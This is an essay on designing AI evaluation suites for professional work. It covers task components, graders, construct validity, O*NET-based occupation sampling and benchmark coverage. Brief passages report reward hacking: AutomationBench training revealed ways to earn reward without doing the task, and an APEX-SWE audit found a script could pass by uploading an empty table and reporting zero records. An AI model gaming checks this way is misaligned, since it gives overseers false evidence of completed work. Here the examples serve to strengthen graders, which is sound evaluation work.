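# Constructing AI evaluation task suites beyond mathematics and coding

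## Task suites and why mathematics and code came first

A task suite, or benchmark, is a fixed collection of tasks with rules for running and scoring them. Researchers and companies run several AI systems through the same suite and compare the scores to judge what each system can do. Many of the best-known suites consist of exam questions, mathematics problems or programming exercises. But people also use AI to draft contracts, discuss symptoms, lay out brochures and ask about local law. Most of that work has no answer key and cannot be checked by running it, as a program can. Suites for these areas have multiplied since 2024, and they cost far more to build and run than a mathematics test.

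### The parts of a task

Each task, or item, in a suite has an instruction, often some files or software to work with, and a way to score the result. *APEX-Agents* (2026), by Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, is a suite of 480 tasks in investment banking, management consulting and corporate law, published by Mercor, which runs a marketplace for professional experts. In one short task, the model must report the price-earnings ratio (the share price divided by the yearly profit per share) of a company with the ticker symbol KVUE, to two decimal places. It must take the price from a valuation spreadsheet and the profit from annual accounts dated 23 December 2025.

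The arithmetic is a single division, so most of the work is finding the right two figures in the input files. To produce these files, Vidgen and colleagues assigned professionals to teams, with roles such as partner or analyst, and had them carry out an invented project over five to ten days. Each project's emails, spreadsheets and slides, 166 files on average, serve as the inputs for a batch of tasks. Many of the files are irrelevant to any given task.

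The model works on the tasks in an environment of nine applications, including mail, a calendar and spreadsheets. Web search is turned off so that later runs have the same conditions. The harness is the software that connects the model to the applications. It gives the model its tools, returns the results and, in APEX-Agents, stops the attempt after 250 steps.

An expert also writes out the correct result, called the reference answer, which here is one number. The model must not be able to see it, so *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) runs each task on a virtual machine with four folders. The model can read the input folder, use the software folder and write only to the output folder. The reference folder is hidden from the model and used only for scoring. The task, the model with its harness, and the machine are separate components, so a tester can swap one model for another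 without changing the tasks.

The grader turns the result into a mark. It can be an answer key, a program, a person or another AI model. APEX-Agents uses a model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which grades answers against a rubric, a written list of criteria that an answer either meets or fails. The grader marks each criterion separately. It receives the instruction, the answer and a log of changes to the files, but no record of how the tested model reached the answer.

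A single criterion, the right figure, would be enough to grade the price-earnings ratio. Legal tasks tend to need more criteria. In APEX-Agents, law tasks average 4.57 criteria, compared with 2.93 for banking tasks. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, summarise a legal task in which the model must decide whether the data exposed in a breach count as personal data under the GDPR, the European Union's privacy law. The task folder also holds files on an unrelated client and on privacy laws from outside the EU. A yes or no answer could be right by luck, so a useful rubric has to cover the reasons too.

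Finally, a rule for the aggregate score turns hundreds of marks into one number. Vidgen and colleagues ran each model eight times on each task and counted a run as a pass only if it met every criterion. Their headline figure, Pass@1, is

$$\text{Pass@1} = \frac{1}{480}\sum_{t=1}^{480}\frac{c_t}{8}$$

where $c_t$ is the number of passes in the eight runs on task $t$. It estimates the chance that the model passes a randomly chosen task on a single try. In January 2026 Gemini 3 Flash led with 24.0%. It passed 36.7% of the tasks at least once in eight runs and 13.4% of them every time, and on average it met 39.5% of the criteria. All four figures describe the same 3,840 runs. How far any of them reflects skill at banking or law is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a score reflects the ability that its name claims.

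### Why easy checking shaped the field

In mathematics and programming, almost every one of these parts is easy to produce. The instruction fits into a paragraph of text and often needs no files. The reference is a number or a set of tests that the program must pass, and a computer marks the answer in moments. Ease of marking also led Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, to use only multiple-choice questions in their exam suite, MMLU, even for law and ethics. They noted that text a model writes freely is "notoriously difficult to evaluate" and has no standard metric.

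The time human grading takes shows how difficult it is to evaluate work outside mathematics and coding. For *GDPval*, an OpenAI suite of professional tasks, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) took three outputs per task from each model and had three professionals compare each output with a human expert's work. Across 220 tasks, that makes 1,980 comparisons per model. Each comparison took more than an hour on average, so the total is roughly a year of one expert's working time. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) also used human graders for *Remote Labor Index*, whose projects included product designs, architecture and games, and they considered automated graders not yet capable of evaluating this work.

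Checks that a program can perform are also useful for training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts a task many times, a program such as a suite's grader scores the attempts, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kinds of attempt that scored well. Shepard and Salimans (2026), in *AutomationBench*, tried this with their own suite at Zapier, a company whose software connects business applications. Their grader looks only at whether the right data ended up in the right application. Training exposed several ways to earn the reward without doing the task, and Shepard and Salimans used these to make the grader stricter. They also check for unwanted actions, so that a model cannot pass by emailing the whole company when the task names one recipient.

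A mathematics or coding suite could therefore give a laboratory both a test and a training signal. Sun and colleagues argue that fields with a widely used, checkable test tend to advance faster, citing the image-recognition suite ImageNet as the prime example. This is plausible, but ImageNet's example does not prove it, because a field that is easy to check may also be easier to learn. The University of Sydney's *What are people actually doing with AI?* adds that companies optimise for what is easy to test and overlook everyday tasks such as editing a report.

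Suites about office work also favour tasks that are easy to check. AutomationBench includes some tasks that call for judgement, such as rating a sales lead, but the model must record its decision by changing a field or status that a program can read. For Agents' Last Exam, Sun and colleagues reject "Design an RPG game with monsters" because it offers nothing objective to check. They accept a task to reproduce an existing game, because software can compare the copy's maps and characters with the original's. However, a model's score on copying a game is weak evidence of how well it can design one.

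### A short history

Around 2018 and 2019, the standard suites for language models were GLUE and SuperGLUE, which tested general language understanding. Models reached roughly human level on each within about a year. Hendrycks and colleagues took this as a sign that the suites missed important parts of language understanding, and in September 2020 they published MMLU. Students had collected its 15,908 questions, in 57 subjects, from free online sources, including practice papers for university and professional exams. In one legal question, the model has to choose from four answers on whether a salesman who ignored a warning sign can recover damages for injuries from an explosive buried in the driveway. Guessing gives an overall score of 25%. The largest version of GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading model, scored 43.9% overall but did little better than guessing on law and morality.

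Broader collections followed in 2022, when BIG-bench brought together a large number of datasets. In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM), Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) instead began by listing the uses and qualities that a full evaluation would have to cover. They then chose what they could feasibly measure and named what was missing, such as languages other than English. They ran 30 models on 16 core scenarios and used seven kinds of metric, including accuracy, calibration, fairness and toxicity. HELM raised the share of those scenarios on which the average model had results from 17.9% to 96.0%.

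From 2024 on, designers began building suites from workplace tasks. *TheAgentCompany* (2024) set its tasks in a simulated software company, partly because some earlier teams had drawn tasks from their own computer histories, which favoured the concerns of computer-science academics. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index came out in October 2025, and several others followed in the first half of 2026. One of these, *JobBench* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026), chose duties with the help of a survey in which more than 1,500 workers rated what they would like to hand over to AI. In *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026), Artificial Analysis, an independent tester of AI models, introduced a suite of linked tasks within four long business projects. It now runs the version set out in its *AA-Briefcase v1.1*. OpenAI's HealthBench covers conversation, and Artificial Analysis describes it as 5,000 health conversations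 with rubrics by physicians.

Meanwhile, researchers built successors to MMLU in other languages. *Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2024) provides MMLU's questions in 42 languages, and its annotators marked which of 2,850 questions depend on knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. *INCLUDE* (Romanou, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) avoids translation by using school, professional and licensing exams from 52 countries in the languages in which local authors wrote them.

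### The end of the old recipe

In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI declared the classic benchmark format obsolete in *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026). It describes that format by four features: the tasks are text only, the answers are easy to grade, an expert needs no more than several hours, and experts still do better than AI. Its main example is GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. GPQA took a long time to reach saturation, but scores are now so near the ceiling that the suite no longer separates models. Epoch AI sees the same in many classic suites for science, mathematics and code. It recommends giving up at least one of the four features and accepting that the resulting suite will take more time and money.

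Tasks that go beyond text can be simple. Epoch AI's staff laid out and numbered the pieces of an IKEA furniture kit, gave models the manual, and asked in which step each piece first appears. The best models got about 40%. For longer tasks, Epoch AI suggests playing many card games in a row, where a human player would improve with practice, or writing a C compiler as good as the ones people use. For results that are hard to grade, it recommends using institutions that already judge human work. The official judges of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad marked AI solutions by the same criteria as the contestants', and law reviews or short-story competitions could do something similar. The remaining option is to use problems that human experts have failed to solve but whose solutions a program can check.

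Most work-based suites lack more than one of the features that made mathematics and code easy to test, such as short tasks, text-only material and easy grading. Projects in the Remote Labor Index involve images, sound and 3D models, took freelancers 28.9 hours on average, and need human graders. GDPval is not easy to grade and is only partly restricted to text, and its tasks take a professional about seven hours. Agents' Last Exam has checkable results, but its tasks come from projects that took experts days or weeks, and the model has to operate desktop software by sight. AA-Briefcase projects span weeks, although models do each task in a separate run, and the grading adds comparisons of quality to a rubric. APEX-Agents keeps more of the features. Its experts estimated that an average task takes under two hours, and its rubric divides grading into true-or-false checks that a model can make.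 HealthBench is text-only but has no answer key. None of these suites is designed to pose problems that professionals cannot solve.

AutomationBench does not fit this scheme well. It uses only text and fully automatic grading, yet at its launch in April 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored only 9.9%. Shepard and Salimans deliberately made the tasks hard by adding irrelevant data, decoy records with similar names, and company policies that override the obvious course of action. On a set of simple workflows without these additions, even the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 97%. So a designer can still build a difficult test with text and automatic grading, at least for a while, if the difficulty comes from the surrounding data and policies rather than the question.

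Global-MMLU and INCLUDE do not fit it either. They keep the short text question and the answer key but change whose knowledge the questions cover, which is not one of Epoch AI's four ingredients. Epoch AI also does not want to abandon reasoning tests altogether. When a model fails at a long piece of real work, a narrower test can help show whether faulty reasoning was the cause.

Ten suites from 2024 to 2026 show the range:

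| Suite | Described by | Tasks | Scoring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDPval | Patwardhan and colleagues | 1,320 requests for work products in 44 US occupations | Experts compare model and human work |
| Remote Labor Index | Mazeika and colleagues | 240 projects, most from freelance platforms | People compare AI and freelancer work |
| APEX-Agents | Vidgen and colleagues | 480 tasks in banking, consulting and corporate law | Rubric, with a model as grader |
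| AA-Briefcase | Artificial Analysis | 91 tasks in four simulated multi-week projects | Rubric plus pairwise comparison |
| Agents' Last Exam | Sun and colleagues | 1,490 task instances in 55 fields of computer-based work | Checks against references and rubrics |
| JobBench | Li and colleagues | 130 tasks in 35 occupations, from duties workers want to delegate | Rubric, with a model as grader |
| AutomationBench | Shepard and Salimans | Over 1,200 office workflows across 47 simulated applications | Program checks the final data |
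| HealthBench | Artificial Analysis | 5,000 health conversations | Rubrics by physicians |
| Global-MMLU | Singh and colleagues | MMLU's exam questions in 42 languages, with labels for cultural content | Answer key |
| INCLUDE | Romanou and colleagues | 197,243 questions from local exams in 44 languages | Answer key |

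## Stating what a score is supposed to show

APEX-Agents reports how often a model meets every criterion on 480 tasks. A law firm reading that score wants to know whether the model is good at legal work, which is a much broader claim. Psychologists faced the same problem decades earlier, because nobody can directly observe anxiety or intelligence either, and the idea of construct validity comes from them.

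### From psychology to machine learning

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) defines a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". It distinguishes several kinds of evidence that a test measures what its users think it does.

Criterion evidence is a correlation between the score and an outcome the tester cares about. A test of how well applicants handle blocks is useful to an employer who doesn't care about that skill if it predicts something the employer does care about. Content evidence comes from the tasks themselves. The designer defines the full range of tasks of interest and samples from it systematically. If the job consists of writing memos, a test in which applicants write memos is a sample of the job.

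Construct evidence is needed when no single outcome or range of tasks fully captures the quality being measured. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation is enough if the test is only used to predict sweating. But if someone claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety, a rival explanation is that high scorers may simply care more about academic success. Further correlations help decide between the two explanations. The test also correlates 0.45 with fellow students' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale (convergent evidence), but hardly at all with social class or career aims (discriminant evidence). The discriminant evidence makes the rival explanation unlikely.

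A criterion can also turn out to be worse than the test. People first trusted the mercury thermometer because it roughly agreed with their sense of touch. It then proved more consistent than touch, and they stopped using touch to check it. Sometimes no accepted criterion exists. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) leaves criterion validity out of its assessment because properties such as a model's situational awareness have no established standard measure.

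Jacobs and Wallach (2021), in *Measurement and Fairness*, brought these ideas into machine learning. They separate the construct from its operationalization, the measurable stand-in that a system uses. Some US health systems wanted to enrol the patients with the greatest care needs in a special programme, and their software used the cost of care as the stand-in for need. Black patients had less access to care, so they had lower costs than white patients with similar needs, and software that predicted costs accurately could still choose the wrong patients. In one such system, only 18% of the patients selected were Black.

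Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree, and they warn against relying on agreement between two measures that share a flaw. Two tools that use arrests as a stand-in for crime will agree whether or not they measure crime well. Similarly, two multiple-choice legal suites could agree because scores on both depend on skill at answering multiple-choice questions.

### Three steps from a score to results at work

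A score describes a model's performance on the tasks in the suite. Using it to predict results at work requires three further inferences, and each needs its own evidence.

The first inference runs from these tasks to all tasks of the same kind. It requires a description of the whole range and a sample that represents it. If a designer draws $n$ tasks at random and the model succeeds on a share $p$ of them, the standard error of that share is

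$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

GDPval's public set has 220 tasks but only five per occupation, so its scores for any one occupation are imprecise. For a model that succeeds half the time, the standard error is about 3 percentage points with 220 tasks and 22 points with five. These figures assume random sampling. If the designer chose tasks because they were easy to obtain, adding more tasks chosen the same way will not remove the bias.

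The second inference is from performance on such tasks to ability in the work. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes two threats to this inference: construct underrepresentation, where the measure covers only part of the ability, and construct-irrelevant variance, where something else, such as fluent or lengthy writing, affects the score. Convergent and discriminant evidence can expose both. Broad claims need a lot of this evidence, and *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) objects that developers have based claims of general reasoning on narrow tests such as graduate-level exam questions.

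The third inference is from ability to results in use, and adding benchmark tasks cannot provide evidence for it. *Design and Report Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) points out that results also depend on whether people adopt the system, how it fits their routines and what rules govern it. Only field studies or trials with real workers can measure those results, but such studies are expensive and often private, and their findings may not apply to other organisations. Benchmarks remain useful because anyone can repeat them and compare systems before deploying one.

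### What 445 benchmark papers did

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined how often researchers supply this kind of evidence. The study began with 46,114 papers from six leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences, covering 2018 to 2024 for three of the conferences and 2020 to 2024 for the other three. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189 papers, and a language model, GPT-4o mini, screened them down to 522. Then 29 expert reviewers read those 522 and kept 445. For each paper kept, a reviewer recorded what it set out to measure, the tasks, the scoring and the claims.

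Most papers (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions concerned contested ideas such as harmlessness. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Readily available data supplied all the tasks in 12.3% of benchmarks and some of the tasks in another 27.0%, while only 17.1% used any random sampling. Exact matching against an answer key was the most common scoring method, at 81.3%, compared with 17.1% for AI judges and 13.0% for human ratings. Only 16.0% of the papers gave uncertainty estimates or statistical tests, and 53.4% offered evidence that their benchmark was valid.

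These percentages are approximate. When a second reviewer coded 46 of the papers, agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies published outside the conferences and any that need audio or video, and its coverage ends before GDPval and the Remote Labor Index appeared. It therefore describes academic practice before most of the professional suites existed.

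Bean and colleagues turned their findings into a checklist with eight headings and tried it on GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems:

| Heading | What a designer should do | How GSM8K does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Define the phenomenon | State scope and exclusions; score sub-skills separately | Clear scope, but one score for reading and logic together |
| Measure only the phenomenon | Control for unrelated skills and answer format | Arithmetic slips can lower the score |
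| Construct a representative dataset | Sample the whole range; check items; vary wording | Diverse, checked questions, but no reworded versions |
| Acknowledge limits of reused data | Document the source and compare results with it | All questions are new |
| Prepare for contamination | Test for leaks; keep some items secret | No secret items; scores drop on similar new questions |
| Use statistics | Justify the sample size; report uncertainty | Large sample, repeated runs |
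| Analyse errors | Find out whether failures come from the target skill | No analysis |
| Justify validity | Connect tasks and scoring to the definition and to real uses | Little on how school maths relates to wider reasoning |

Researchers have concluded that GSM8K is generally valid as a test of school mathematics but less convincing as a test of logical reasoning. The questions are the same in both cases, so the benchmark's validity depends on what its scores are claimed to show.

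### Naming the activity, the setting and the product

For office and professional work, Hua and colleagues propose that a designer first name the work activity, then specify the setting in which the model does it, and then score the output the work should produce.

Labels such as "legal" or "healthcare" are too broad for the first step, because each covers many different activities. "Summarisation" is too narrow, because it is only one part of a job. "Desktop task" mixes several activities in one score, so a reader cannot tell which of them caused a failure. Hua and colleagues used O\*NET, a US government database that describes occupations by their tasks, skills and work activities, to look for a level in between. They took 12,464 task descriptions from knowledge-work occupations, rewrote a core set of 8,372 without the professional vocabulary, and grouped similar ones by computer. An expert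 panel then merged the groups into 18 activities: analysis, administration, design, inspection, troubleshooting, record-keeping, teaching, procedure execution, representation, coordination, creative production, fabrication, appraisal, advising, investigation, emergency response, self-study and rule enforcement. Analysis has the most task descriptions (1,732) and rule enforcement the fewest (30), but these counts do not measure how many people do the work.

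The setting covers the materials and tools available, the role and its limits, and the stage of the workflow. If the suite provides exactly the right documents, a high score is little evidence that the model could have found them itself. The product is whatever a colleague would need to check, approve or continue the work.

Hua and colleagues applied the steps to examples from three suites. In a GDPval task, the model builds a tool for assessing the risk of applicants for US federal grants. Graders compare it with an expert's version, so the score supports a claim about how well the model produces a specified compliance document. Nobody uses the tool to review a grant or tests whether it would hold up in an audit. OfficeQA Pro contains questions about a large collection of US Treasury bulletins. In one task, the model adjusts defence spending from 1940 and 1953 for inflation, and the grader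 checks only the final number. An analyst would also provide a table of sources and calculations for others to check.

The third suite, Mercor's APEX-SWE, tests software engineering by running the model's programs. For a revised version of their paper, Hua and colleagues audited the tests for 25 of its tasks and found 13 in which a program could pass with wrong data in its output. They judged this mostly from the test code, and confirmed it in two tasks by running counterexamples. One task is to archive records from a customer-support system. A script can pass all 14 tests by uploading an empty table and reporting zero archived records, without ever contacting the system. Partly for this reason, the revised version lists the required product and the part that the grader checks in separate fields.

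### A definition of contract review

Suppose a designer wants a suite for contract review. As a label this is nearly as vague as "legal", since it could mean anything from spotting a missing date to advising on a merger. A usable definition could read:

> The task is to check the other side's first draft of a software supply contract under English law against the client's written negotiating rules, and to return a marked-up draft and a covering note that a supervising lawyer can check and send.

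In Hua and colleagues' terms, this is mainly inspection, with some advising. The model gets the draft, the client's rules, any agreements the draft refers to, and a few outdated or irrelevant files. It can search and edit documents. It may propose changes but must refer anything outside the client's rules to the supervising lawyer.

The work includes several sub-skills that deserve separate scores:

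- finding the relevant clauses and noticing missing ones
- working out how clauses affect each other
- comparing the result with the client's rules
- telling serious problems from trivial ones
- drafting replacement wording
- recognising what to refer upwards

The second of these is easy to overlook. A clause that limits damages to twelve months' "Fees" may look acceptable until the reader finds that a definition thirty pages earlier restricts "Fees" to the set-up charge.

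The definition excludes negotiation, finding out what the client wants, judging whether the deal makes business sense, and contracts of other types or under other legal systems. It also excludes skill with a word processor's markup feature. To keep that skill from affecting the score, the designer could accept either marked-up text or a plain list of edits, and check whether results differ between the two formats.

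*A shared standard for valid measurement of generative AI systems' capabilities* offers a template for the final claim, which states the amount of a concept in a population of instances. Here the population is first drafts of software supply contracts under English law, and the amount is the share for which the model returns a review that experienced lawyers would accept without substantive corrections. If the designer draws 100 such contracts at random and lawyers accept 60 of the reviews, the estimate is 60%, with a 95% interval from roughly 50% to 70%.

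The score would not show that the model can replace a contract lawyer, or that using it would save a firm time. To test the time savings, the firm would need to compare lawyers working with and without the model, including the time they spend checking its reviews.

### Do concepts made for people fit models?

Cronbach and Meehl wrote about attributes of people, and one can object that their concepts do not carry over to AI models. A professional exam can test a small part of the law and still be informative about a person, because people who know that part have usually studied the rest. A model's score on the tested part may not indicate how well it knows the rest. The questions may have been in its training data, or it may fail when someone rewords them.

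Some evidence supports the objection. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, recounts that Ilić and Gignac tried to fit a standard theory of human cognitive abilities to the benchmark scores of 591 models and could not find an acceptable fit. Instead, they found mostly one general factor, which accounted for 65.6% of the variation in scores. Kearns suspected that this factor was largely model size. Bigger models do better on almost everything, and human test-takers have no equivalent of a parameter count (the number of adjustable values in a model).

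Kearns tested this on 4,395 openly available models and 19 sets of multiple-choice puzzles from BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of difficult BIG-bench tasks. The standard method, factor analysis, assumes

$$B = LF + E$$

where $B$ holds the scores, $F$ each model's hidden abilities, $L$ how strongly each puzzle set depends on each ability, and $E$ the errors specific to a set. Kearns's "structured capabilities model" makes two changes. It lets the abilities depend on the logarithm of the parameter count, and it lets scores rise along an S-shaped curve that starts at the level of random guessing.

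With the standard method, one general factor accounted for 72% of the variation the puzzle sets shared. Both changes together produced three sizeable factors, at 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns interprets them roughly as simple counting and parsing, a feel for meaning (as in detecting sarcasm), and multi-step reasoning. Kearns concludes that the general factor was a proxy for size, but the results support this only in part. Using the S-shaped curve without size gave almost the same factors (41%, 37% and 14%), so the curve seems to have broken up the general factor. Including size did improve two standard measures that balance a statistical model's fit against its complexity.

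Kearns also used the estimated abilities to predict scores on a puzzle set left out of the analysis. The average squared error was 1.156, against 1.473 for a rival method, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.637). The sample also raises doubts, because Kearns dropped only models with missing results, while Ilić and Gignac had cut their sample from 3,862 models to 591 to remove redundant ones. Developers may also release only the models that did well in their own tests, so it is unclear what population any such sample represents.

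Kearns answers the objection by keeping the methods but dropping the list of human abilities and deriving the groupings from models' own scores. This is consistent with the original theory. Cronbach and Meehl did not assume that the parts of a construct correlate. They recommended checking the correlations and, where these are weak, dividing the construct into more meaningful parts. Kearns's puzzle sets suggest that some skills are closely related in models and others barely are, with correlations ranging from 0.11 to 0.93.

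The objection is strongest against inferring professional ability from an exam score. It is weaker against a work sample, which tests the behaviour the user wants, so the main question is whether the sample covers the work. But a designer has to cover more of the work directly when testing models than when testing people. A lawyer who rewrites a liability clause well has almost certainly read the definitions it depends on, but a designer can't assume the same of a model, so the contract-review suite needs tasks that check whether the model has used those definitions.

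## Choosing which occupations and activities to sample

To support claims about professional work in general, a task suite needs to sample from a list of all such work, called a sampling frame. GDPval and JobBench both use the US government's O\*NET database as their sampling frame. A suite that tests only one activity, such as contract review, can start from that activity instead.

### O\*NET as a sampling frame

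One of the two ways O\*NET sorts work is by occupation. It divides the US economy into 98 minor groups, 459 broad occupations and 1,016 occupations, and collects data on 923 of the occupations. Each occupation has a list of task statements. Credit analysts, for example, study financial statements to work out how risky a loan is. The current release, O\*NET 31.0, has 18,838 task statements.

The other way is by activity, regardless of who does the work. O\*NET's *Data Dictionary* (2026) sets out three levels of activity. Task statements link to 2,087 detailed work activities. Each of these belongs to exactly one of 332 intermediate activities, and each of those belongs to one of 41 general ones. For example, "Review art or design materials" belongs to studying the details of artistic productions, which belongs to "Getting Information". A designer can therefore look up the activities in a chosen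 set of jobs, or the jobs that involve a chosen activity.

O\*NET also rates most tasks, largely by surveying people who do the job. It rates relevance as a percentage, importance on a scale up to 5, and frequency in seven steps from "yearly or less" to "hourly or more". A task is "core" to an occupation if its relevance is at least 67% and its average importance is at least 3.0. None of the three ratings measures how long a task takes. Designers get wage and employment data from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which uses the same system of occupation codes.

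### How GDPval chose 44 occupations

Patwardhan and colleagues began with the sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Nine qualified, from information (5.4%) to real estate (13.8%), and together they make up about three-quarters of the economy. The researchers assigned each occupation to the sector that employs the most people in it. They calculated each occupation's total wages by multiplying employment by average annual pay, or by hourly pay times 2,080 hours when only hourly pay was available.

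GDPval selected the five predominantly digital occupations with the highest total wages in each sector. Retail has only four on the final list, so the total is 44. People in these occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year.

To decide whether an occupation was predominantly digital, Patwardhan and colleagues had a language model, GPT-4o, label each of its O\*NET tasks as digital or non-digital. They gave each task $i$ a score $a_i$ that averages its frequency $f_i$, importance $m_i$ and relevance $r_i$, each divided by its maximum. The digital share $D$ is the digital tasks' part of the total score, and it had to reach 60%:

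$$a_i = \frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{f_i}{7}+\frac{m_i}{5}+\frac{r_i}{100}\right), \qquad D = \frac{\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{digital}} a_i}{\sum_i a_i} \ge 0.60$$

Take an invented occupation, exhibition coordinator, with five tasks:

| Task | Label | Frequency | Importance | Relevance | Score | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Update the loans database | Digital | 5 | 4.0 | 95 | 0.821 | 23.5% |
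| Draft loan agreements | Digital | 3 | 4.5 | 88 | 0.736 | 21.1% |
| Write the annual loans report | Digital | 1 | 2.5 | 60 | 0.414 | 11.9% |
| Unpack and inspect artworks | Non-digital | 4 | 4.8 | 95 | 0.827 | 23.7% |
| Install artworks | Non-digital | 3 | 4.2 | 80 | 0.690 | 19.8% |

Three of the five tasks are digital, so a simple count gives 60% and the occupation would just qualify. The weighted share is 23.5 + 21.1 + 11.9 = 56.5%, so the occupation doesn't qualify. But inspecting an artwork usually ends with typing up a condition report. If GPT-4o labelled that task digital for this reason, the weighted share would rise to 80.2% and the occupation would qualify.

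The weights also differ fairly little between tasks. The coordinator writes the annual report once a year and updates the database every day, yet the report has half the weight of the database updates. The digital share is therefore a poor guide to how much of the working day people spend at a computer.

Patwardhan and colleagues checked their digital shares against an established economic measure of what occupations involve. Occupations with higher digital shares scored higher on non-routine cognitive work and lower on manual work. This supports the digital shares on average, but is weak evidence about occupations near the threshold. Registered nurses, recreation workers and front-line police supervisors all made the final list, which suggests that GPT-4o applied the label "digital" broadly.

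Choosing by sector can also favor occupations with much lower total wages. Real estate has the largest share of GDP, but much of that is rent, including the rent that statisticians assume homeowners pay themselves. GDPval's five real estate occupations earn about $62 billion a year in total, while its five in professional and technical services earn about $741 billion. Concierges were selected with total wages of $1.8 billion, but an occupation in professional services with $100 billion would not have been. GDPval has the same number of public tasks for concierges as for software developers, so an unweighted average score does not reflect the wages that guided the selection.

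After choosing an occupation, designers must also decide which parts of it to test. Patwardhan and colleagues asked the experts who wrote the tasks to match them to O\*NET's task statements. The 220 public tasks cover 26 of the 41 general work activities (63.4%), but only 208 of 1,470 task statements (14.15%). The 1,470 presumably includes only statements for the chosen occupations.

Other suites cover even less of the occupations they name. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) reports a score of 0.88 for economists, but its questions involve only two of the ten intermediate activities relevant to them. For purchasing coordinators, the questions involve one in ten. Hua and colleagues point out that a benchmark can be named after a whole profession while sampling a small fraction of its work.

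### What 43 agent benchmarks cover

Developers rarely rely on a single suite such as GDPval. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) examined 43 benchmarks with a total of 72,342 tasks. They included only benchmarks where the model acts step by step in an environment such as a browser or desktop, and where at least some tasks resemble real work.

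They built two trees from O\*NET. The "domain" tree runs from 23 job families through occupations to individual tasks. The "skill" tree ends in the 41 general work activities. For each benchmark task, they gave GPT-5 the instruction and the branches of both trees, and asked it to pick every branch that applied. To save money, they mapped a sample of 10,288 tasks, drawing tasks from each benchmark in batches of five until new batches added little coverage.

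GPT-5 found a valid domain for 91.2% of the tasks and a valid skill for 95.5%. Wang and colleagues give two different descriptions of the human check. In the main text, two annotators reviewed 90 tasks, with agreement of 90.9% on domains and 89.3% on skills. In the appendix, three graduate students reviewed 20 tasks per benchmark, with agreement of 92% and 93%. Most of the labels seem sound under either description. Disagreements tended to involve vague tasks such as building a music recommendation system, which could belong to media or to computing.

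Coverage is the share of branches that at least one task touches. For a set of tasks $\mathcal{E}$ and a tree $T$,

$$c(\mathcal{E},T)=\frac{|\varphi(\mathcal{E})|}{|P(T)|}$$

where $\varphi(\mathcal{E})$ is the set of branches GPT-5 assigned to the tasks and $P(T)$ is the set of all branches in the tree. Together the 43 benchmarks covered 56.5% of domains and 85.4% of skills. These percentages match 13 of the 23 job families and 35 of the 41 activities, so a single task in one occupation seems to be enough to cover a whole family. GDPval's public tasks alone covered 47.8% of domains and 58.5% of skills, more than almost any other benchmark in the study.

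Benchmark tasks are distributed very unevenly across occupations and activities. Computer and mathematical work accounts for 7.6% of US employment but dominates the benchmarks. Wang and colleagues estimate that management work is 88% digital, architecture and engineering 71%, and legal work 70%. Yet management accounts for only 1.4% of the examples, architecture and engineering 0.7%, and law 0.3%. Among activities, much of the benchmarking effort goes to "Getting Information" and "Working with Computers", which represent only 3.1% and 2.4% of employment when each occupation's workers are weighted by the activity's importance to their job.

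A suite can have high coverage despite this concentration because a single task is enough to cover a branch. If 966 of 1,000 tasks tested one activity and the other 34 each tested a different one, the collection would cover 35 of 41 activities, or 85.4%, the same figure that Wang and colleagues found. A task can also count towards several branches. A programming task may involve getting information, analysing data and working with computers, and 32.6% of the tasks Wang and colleagues mapped needed four or more skills. Skill coverage can therefore rise without adding any tasks outside software. A designer who reports coverage should also report each branch's share of the tasks.

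Coverage figures also depend on who does the mapping. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) assigned 452 public benchmarks, about ten times as many as Wang and colleagues examined, to the same 41 activities and found that they covered only 24. It mapped whole benchmarks, whereas Wang and colleagues mapped individual tasks and included a few benchmarks on physical and social situations. Even 24 may be too high, since the paper counts "Assisting and Caring for Others" as covered by 21 benchmarks, including the multiple-choice suite MMLU.

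The number of examples is an imperfect measure of effort. Only nine Remote Labor Index projects were available to map, and each counts as much as one task from WebShop, a simulated online shop. The study also doesn't measure how much attention developers give each benchmark. I don't expect either problem to reverse the finding about management and law, because the gaps are so large.

Wang and colleagues attribute the pattern mainly to the convenience of work that is easy to check, and recommend either targeting neglected digital fields or spreading tasks widely.

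### Sampling what workers want to delegate

Li and colleagues object to choosing work by its economic value. They argue that this frames AI as a replacement for workers, and that a benchmark should favour the duties workers would like to hand over.

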